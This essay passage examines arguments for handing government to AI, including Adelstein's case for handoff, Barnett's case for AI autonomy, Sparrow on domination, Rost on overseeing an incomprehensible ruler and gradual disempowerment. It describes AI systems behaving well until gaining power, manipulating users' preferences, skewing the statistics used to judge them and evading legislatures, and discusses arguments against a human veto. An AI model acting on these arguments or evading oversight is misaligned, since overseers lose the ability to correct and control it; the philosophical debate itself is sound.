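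This proof assumes that the woman buys what is best for her, and it takes her preferences as given. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, questions both assumptions for an economy full of AI systems that choose for people and influence what they want. In Perrier's version, a person's welfare depends on her goods, on her rights over her own choices, and on institutions such as rules against manipulation. Satisfying a preference that someone else induced in her is not worth the same to her as satisfying one she formed herself.

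Suppose a cruise company pays an adviser, who spends two years giving the woman a taste for cruises. Without the adviser's influence, she would have preferred walking holidays. She now pays £2,000 for a cruise and enjoys it. On the usual reading of the theorem, this outcome is efficient because she bought what she preferred. But if the induced preference counts for less, a walking holiday at the same price might have made her better off, and the seller could have made the same profit. The market can then be inefficient even though its customers are contented, because the proof relies on the assumption that she would already have bought anything better that she could afford, and that assumption no longer holds.

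Perrier claims only that the theorem no longer guarantees that such a market is efficient, not that the market must be inefficient. To restore the guarantee, a society would have to regulate the manipulation, for instance by making the adviser's owner pay for the harm or by banning it. Perrier then proves a wider version of the theorem that assumes this and several other conditions.

One of these conditions concerns advisers whose goals differ slightly from their users' welfare. Perrier shows that, in well-behaved cases, the loss from letting such an adviser choose is at most twice the largest error in its scoring. If the adviser never misjudges an option by more than 3 points, it might give a score of 77 to both the best option, worth 80 to the woman, and another worth only 74. If it picks the second, she loses 6 points. That hardly matters for one purchase, but if the losses add up, she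 could lose 240 points over forty such decisions.

A hedonist would reject Perrier's starting point, because the cruise gives the woman as much pleasure whoever made her want it. Anyone who accepts it needs a way to tell which preferences are induced, and Perrier offers none. The woman may like walking only because her father took her up hills as a child. As with conditioning in the World State, it would help to ask whether she could still question the influence. She could ask other people whether her father was right about hills. If she now takes all her questions to the adviser, she will probably ask it about cruises too, and so rely on the source of the preference to judge it.

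## Handing government to AI: the case for it and the replies

Someone who asks an AI adviser about everything can still vote for human politicians. However, Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was over 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. Some respondents may have been expressing dissatisfaction with politicians rather than support for government by AI.

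Proposals differ in how much they leave to the public. The physicist César Hidalgo wants every citizen to have a bot that learns her political views and negotiates laws with other people's bots. The author Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy", in which computers infer what people want from their travel, shopping and online searches. Lechterman doubts that such data show what people value, since they also record impulse-buying and hours of gloomy scrolling. Both schemes try to follow citizens' preferences, but Lechterman also imagines an "algocrat" that could overrule them. This AI would have read everything in digital form and would consider what citizens want, but it would govern by its own judgement of justice and the common good.

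### Adelstein's case for handoff

In June 2026 Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argued for something close to an algocrat in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026). He wrote the essay while a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He uses "handoff" to mean that AI systems make most high-stakes decisions.

Adelstein expects AI to surpass humans in virtue, competence and speed. Evolution shaped people without regard for morality, whereas developers can try to make an AI as compassionate and honest as they like. A superintelligent system would also be better at hard factual questions, such as how to stop a small group from destroying everyone else with some future technology. If technology advances very quickly, governments may have to respond faster than any human can think.

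The argument from speed is persuasive, but it supports handing over only urgent decisions, not ones like setting the pension age, which a country can take years to settle. The argument from virtue depends on what developers choose to build and whether their methods work. Adelstein thinks current models are already nicer and more reflective than people, and says he would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. But being pleasant in conversation is easy for a chatbot, and a president has to disappoint people. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave better-than-average ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them, so the manner people like in an assistant may not be what they need in a ruler.

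Adelstein does not want to hand power to today's models. He sets six conditions:

- **Alignment:** there is strong evidence that the AI is not secretly pursuing goals of its own.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** it wants to find moral truths, sometimes reaches views that people do not hold, and changes its mind in response to new evidence.
- **No lock-in:** it does not make its present values permanent without a very good reason.
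- **Coherence:** its preferences are fairly stable and change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence:** it is vastly more capable than humans before it takes over most decisions.
- **Testing:** it has done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and has advised humans on major decisions for a time.

Some of these would be hard to check. Adelstein suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. They could judge its arguments up to roughly their own level, but they have no agreed answers to mark it against. The same doubt came up when Adelstein discussed his proposal on a Forethought podcast. Running a company is also an imperfect test, because customers can go elsewhere, and because an AI that wanted more power would have a reason to behave well until it had that power.

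Even a reliable test would reveal only the AI's present values. Adelstein wants the AI to keep revising its values as it reflects, so people would be giving power to whatever it later became. He replies that human values will also change greatly over long periods, and that nobody should want to fix them forever. We would be horrified if the ancient Egyptians had imposed theirs on every later society. This is a good argument against freezing values, but people who revise their own values can at least reject a change they dislike.

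Adelstein would judge whether an AI is aligned by checking whether it stayed friendly when it could have got away with misbehaving, or would look for ways to read its motives from its internal workings. He adds that in 500 years we will surely either know whether we have solved the problem or be dead. But people could also survive under a ruler that looks after them badly. In Huxley's World State, for example, citizens are mostly cheerful, and few of them could say what is wrong.

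### Whose good the AI would pursue

Adelstein aims for the good of all sentient beings, of which human wellbeing is a small part. He wants AI systems to find out what is objectively best, if anything is, and do it. If they discover there are no moral facts, he wants them to govern by a compromise among the moral theories people would accept after ideal reflection. He pictures a parliament where each theory has seats in proportion to its supporters. For example, totalists, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, might have half the seats. People who see no moral reason to create extra happy lives might have 30%, and those who think a new life is good only if its wellbeing is above a certain level might have the other 20%.

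Adelstein guesses that this compromise would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future without such guidance would achieve less than a tenth of what the compromise would. He thinks the best future depends on the right answers to several very hard ethical questions, and that wrong answers could lose almost all of its value. He expects people without guidance to waste most of the resources in space, because few of them try to do as much good as they can. He also expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital minds, which run on computers. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more of them than humans, though he says not to take the number literally. Humans might neglect these minds, as they now neglect the suffering of wild animals.

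The good of these beings could conflict with the good of people. If an acre of computers could hold far more happiness than an acre of farmland, an AI that counted every sentient being equally would have a reason to replace the farmland with computers. Adelstein suggests a deal to prevent this. Humans would keep the solar system and run it as they liked, and the AI would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. He thinks most people have no particular wish to use distant galaxies. He admits that what the AI did there might still horrify them, for instance if it created enormous numbers of beings whose lives were barely worth living.

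The deal would protect people well as long as the AI kept to it. But if humans could not enforce it, they would live in the solar system much as a slave lives in a kind master's house.

Adelstein rejects the proposal that AI advise and humans decide. He argues that people would ignore the advice they most needed, because they have already made the moral changes they were willing to make. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. The comparison works when both want the same result, as a beginner and Carlsen both want checkmate, but a farmer and an AI may disagree about whether the farm should exist. Her veto might be a moral mistake, as Adelstein would say, but it would also protect her interests. Mill thought people's interests were safe only when they could stand up for them. Anyone who cares chiefly about human wellbeing therefore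 has a reason to keep the veto, though Adelstein does not share that reason.

### Would people lose their vote?

The obvious objection to handoff is that it takes away people's say in how they are governed. Adelstein replies that refusing it could disenfranchise many more beings. One of his preferred ways to hand over power is to give digital minds political rights. There could be so many of them that they would eventually make nearly all decisions by voting. If they deserved the vote, humans could keep control only by denying it to them, which is hard to reconcile with the principles that gave most humans the vote.

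This reply is strong if digital minds are conscious and have interests, though nobody yet knows how to establish this. It also depends on digital minds voting independently. A company that could copy a loyal digital voter ten million times could win most elections, and liberal principles do not require anyone to accept that.

Adelstein also points out that we already hand power to elected representatives, and that societies pass it to the next generation without ever deciding to. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and the next generation takes over as the old one retires and dies. Handoff would take power from people who are still using it.

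He finds it plausible that voting matters only as a means to good decisions. Nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should help decide which treatments to develop. Even if participation has value of its own, he argues, the stakes are large enough to outweigh it, since each human's loss of influence would allow benefits to billions of other beings. That calculation is no more reliable than its estimate of how many such beings there will be, and it would justify removing almost any human right that got in the way.

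### A friendly master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that even a friendly superintelligence would be disastrous for human freedom. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Much of the work on AI safety tries to ensure that a superintelligence would treat us kindly. Sparrow replied in 2023, using Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of domination, that the pets of kind owners are still pets. People would not be free even if the AI asked what they wanted and listened carefully to the answers, because citizens are free under a government only if they can overthrow it as a last resort, and people could not overthrow something so much cleverer than they were.

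Sparrow thinks we would be unfree even if the AI's designers could guarantee that it would never want to harm us, because it could still harm us if it did want to. For us to be free, it would have to be unable to act against our interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that a machine with such limits would count as an agent, or that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also be dangerous if it had a mistaken idea of our interests. He concludes that we have strong reason to stop research that might produce a superintelligence.

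Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also give us reason to hope that God does not exist. A perfectly good God would know our interests better than we do and have more power than any machine, and nobody could remove him. So if Sparrow is right, God would dominate us too. People who would welcome such a God must therefore reject part of Sparrow's argument.

Someone who hopes there is no God can accept this conclusion. Others could say that an AI differs from God because people have to decide whether to build it. People might be content to live under a power that had always existed and still think it reckless to create one.

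Luck has a better reply to the claim that a machine unable to want certain things would not be an agent. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less capable of acting. If an AI were incapable of wanting to harm us in the same way, the condition in "it could if it wanted to" could never be met. People might then be free by Sparrow's own standard. The disagreement would be about whether engineers could build such a machine and whether anyone else could be sure they had succeeded.

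Pettit might still object that the only check on this machine is its own character. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mentions a possible outside check, in which a group of AI systems sets up institutions that limit its members' power over humans. Systems that cared about people could restrain those that did not, as courts restrain ministers. That would protect people from a single bad ruler, but they would still depend on the group's goodwill unless they shared control of the institutions.

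### Could democracy become obsolete?

Sparrow's argument is about freedom, but most people probably also value democracy because it tends to protect rights, prevent wars and make countries richer. Lechterman points out that if an AI reliably produced better results, anyone who values democracy only for its results would be morally obliged to give it up and let the AI govern.

Another defence of democracy is that giving some people more power than others treats the rest as inferior. Lechterman doubts that this argument rules out the algocrat, because it would not live among us or expect privileges, and its greater intelligence would not insult anyone in particular. But engineers would have to maintain the algocrat's computers and control access to the building, and if they became a ruling class, the argument would apply to them.

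Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, likewise argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by AI. Estlund, for instance, worries that graduates given extra votes may share the blind spots of their class or race. That objection might lose its force when the ruler is an AI, because an AI belongs to no class or race, though an AI may have learned prejudices from what people have written.

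Donahue himself objects that every form of epistocracy, including rule by AI, gives a people too little opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. He means what a people achieves together, since individuals could still be brave or generous under any government. When a country abolishes slavery after decades of petitions, boycotts and votes, its citizens have achieved something together. If an AI had abolished slavery on its first day in office, the slaves would have been free decades sooner, but the citizens would have had no part in it.

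The slaves would surely have preferred the AI. A people's chance to achieve something is a poor reason to leave a grave injustice in place, especially when the victims don't get the credit. It is a better reason to let people settle questions where a slow or mistaken answer does limited harm, such as how to commemorate a war. Donahue says his objection should guide how we bring digital technology into politics, however good the technology becomes at finding correct answers.

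Lechterman describes the related loss of seeing society as partly one's own work. People who help make their laws can see it that way, but under an AI they might feel like strangers in it, however well it governed. People who lose every vote may already feel this way. Lechterman thinks it is unclear how much the loss matters, and that many people would accept it in exchange for much less injustice.

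### A ruler nobody can understand

Citizens who handed over power would presumably want reasons for what the AI did with it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and citizens have roughly similar minds. To test this, he imagines a superintelligence that tries to do its job and has limited powers, such as checking whether countries keep to a treaty. Humans can suspend or dissolve its role and must renew its authority at regular intervals.

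Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its developer kept its workings secret. Publishing those workings would have solved that problem. But if a superintelligence governs well because it can think in ways that humans can't, publishing its reasoning would not help people judge it. An AI that acted only on reasons people could follow would be easier to hold to account, but Rost thinks it would lose its advantage. It might lose only part of that advantage, since people can often check a solution they could never have found.

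Citizens might instead judge the AI by its record, which is all that Raz's theory of authority requires. A patient can tell whether her pain has stopped without understanding the drug. Rost thinks this is the most promising defence of AI rule, but that it gets weaker as the gap in ability grows. The AI's policies might change so much that nobody could work out what would have happened without them, and it could influence the statistics people used to judge it. Citizens could see whether they had enough to eat, but would have more trouble assessing a claim that the AI had prevented a war, or that a painful policy would pay off in forty years.

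Ordinary institutions are subject to several checks, so one can work when another fails. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer a legislature's questions, and politicians can replace its governors. Rost argues that with a superintelligence these checks would weaken together, because all of them require overseers who can judge how well it is doing. A legislature might have the legal power to overrule the AI but not know when to use it, and the AI might be able to evade the legislature's orders.

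The limits on the AI's powers might not last either. If it handled treaties well, legislatures could vote to give it trade, then public health, then defence. Each vote would be democratic, but together they would be much like the forty decisions that the woman handed to her adviser. Rost thinks constitutional limits and independent reviewers might slow this down, but that nobody yet has a theory of what it would mean to contest the decisions of a ruler so far beyond one's understanding.

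### Losing power without giving it up

People could also lose control of their governments without ever agreeing to let an AI rule. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued this in 2025, calling the process "gradual disempowerment". Governments have had to take some account of their citizens because they needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Companies needed citizens as workers. If machines did these jobs better and more cheaply, a state could fund itself mainly by taxing AI companies' profits and would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated, healthy or content.

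The argument doesn't depend on a hostile AI or a plot. A company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced them with AI. Companies that grew rich from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people. Teaching each AI to obey its owner would not stop this, because the owners would be under the same pressure to compete. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction, since the machine economy might take resources that people need to live. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

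Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, an apparent counterexample because they no longer work, but pensioners vote, and many of the people who pay for them are their children or expect to be pensioners themselves. Economic usefulness may have protected people more than they realised. Whether people without jobs could keep protection like that of pensioners depends on whether their votes would still count for much when the state no longer needed their work.

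Adelstein thinks a good handoff might look rather like gradual disempowerment, except that the AI systems in charge would be morally scrupulous and would not just seek profit. He also expects humans to lose control eventually whatever they do, because AI will be so much more capable. If so, the best they can do is influence which machines take over. But even if people could not keep control for a million years, they might reasonably want to keep it for another century.

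Matthew Barnett goes further in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, arguing that losing power peacefully could be good even if the AI systems had goals of their own. His example is the landed aristocracy, which lost most of its influence after the Industrial Revolution. Many aristocrats still did well, because industry created new wealth without taking much of theirs. Humans might likewise grow richer as their share of power shrinks.

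Barnett also argues that we should not deny freedom to a sophisticated mind because it runs on a computer. Parents let a child grow up and pursue her own goals, and would be horrified by a plan to breed genetically engineered people who existed only to serve them. He judges minds by whether they have meaningful preferences, a view close to desire theory, so he counts an AI's frustrated wishes as a loss. He accepts that we know much less about AI systems than about children and should extend freedoms to AI cautiously. But he thinks legal freedoms would give AI systems less reason to rebel.

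The moral argument is hard to dismiss if AI systems have such preferences. The reassurance about humans is weaker, because Barnett defines peaceful disempowerment as a change in which people keep their rights and do not become dramatically poorer. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether anything would make a society of machines keep to those terms. A retired person can live on her savings because courts protect them. Savings might not protect people for long if they no longer had much influence over the courts, or if machines invested so much better that the machines came to own nearly everything.

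A reader of Barnett's post questioned the aristocracy comparison for a different reason. Factory workers and merchants gained on the aristocrats because they earned money, but AI systems might earn barely enough to cover their running costs. Humans begin with all the wealth, so they could keep most of it unless they gave it away. This would benefit people who own a lot, but not those who own nothing but their ability to work.

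### What are the odds worth?

An invented example shows how much depends on whether an AI stays benevolent. Suppose that self-rule gives people an average wellbeing of 70 out of 100. AI rule gives them 90 if the AI remains benevolent and 0 if it does not. If *p* is the probability that it remains benevolent, AI rule has the higher expected value only if

90*p* > 70

which means that *p* must be greater than about 78%. A high chance of good behaviour each year may not be enough. An AI with a 1% chance of going bad every year has only about a 78% chance of lasting 25 years.

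A right to take power back changes the sum. Suppose that if the AI goes bad, people notice and remove it with probability *r*, and then govern themselves at a level of 60, because they are out of practice and have some damage to repair. AI rule now has the higher expected value if

90*p* + 60*r*(1 − *p*) > 70

| Chance that people remove a bad AI | Chance of lasting benevolence needed |
|---|---|
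| 0% | 78% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 56% |
| 100% | 33% |

A right of dismissal that always worked would therefore make AI rule a much better bet. But to use it well, people must be able to tell a bad ruler from a good one. Suppose they cannot, and have a 50% chance of dismissing the AI whether it is good or bad. A benevolent AI then averages 75, because half the time people dismiss it and fall to 60. A bad one averages 30. AI rule is now worth choosing only if the chance that the AI is benevolent is at least about 89%, so people would do better with no right of dismissal than with one they used at random. If Rost is correct that people could not judge a superintelligence, writing the right into a constitution would not be enough.

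Adelstein wants an early handoff to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. This is compatible with his opposition to a veto, since people can keep the power to dismiss a ruler without interfering in its daily decisions. But he also thinks keeping power in human hands is not obviously less risky than giving it to AI, because humans too have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. The Forethought podcast discusses whether people should instead "tie ourselves to the mast" and make handoff permanent. But Odysseus stayed at the mast only until his ship passed the Sirens. A permanent handoff would be closer to the slavery contract, and it would also bind people not yet born.

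The figures include no risk of disaster under self-rule, though there may be one. If humans had a 10% chance of ruining everything by themselves, the expected value of self-rule would fall to 63, and AI rule would need only a 70% chance of lasting benevolence to match it. The figures also leave out the option of governing ourselves with AI advice. If that yielded 75, AI rule would need a chance of about 83%. Because the figures are averages, a ruler could score 90 while treating a minority as badly as Bhutan treated the Lhotshampa.

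Bales separates three things people might lose to AI: freedom from illegitimate power over them, the ability to build a flourishing life, and influence over where civilisation goes. A wellbeing score measures the second fairly well. People with a score of 90 under a benevolent AI would still have lost their influence over civilisation and, in Sparrow's view, their freedom from illegitimate power. Someone who thinks these losses make a life go worse can lower the score. If it falls to 80, the chance of lasting benevolence would have to exceed 87.5% to justify the handover. Others may think the losses are wrongs regardless of their effect on wellbeing, and they will not accept any score as compensation.

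Adelstein would object that the sum counts only humans. By his guesses, a future without handoff would have less than 1% of the value of the best one. If the best future scores 100 and a failed handoff scores 0, handoff has the higher expected value whenever its chance of success is above 1%. But a failed handoff could score far below 0 if it filled the universe with suffering minds, which is one reason Adelstein wants to solve alignment first. In either case, the wellbeing of people on Earth would hardly affect the result.
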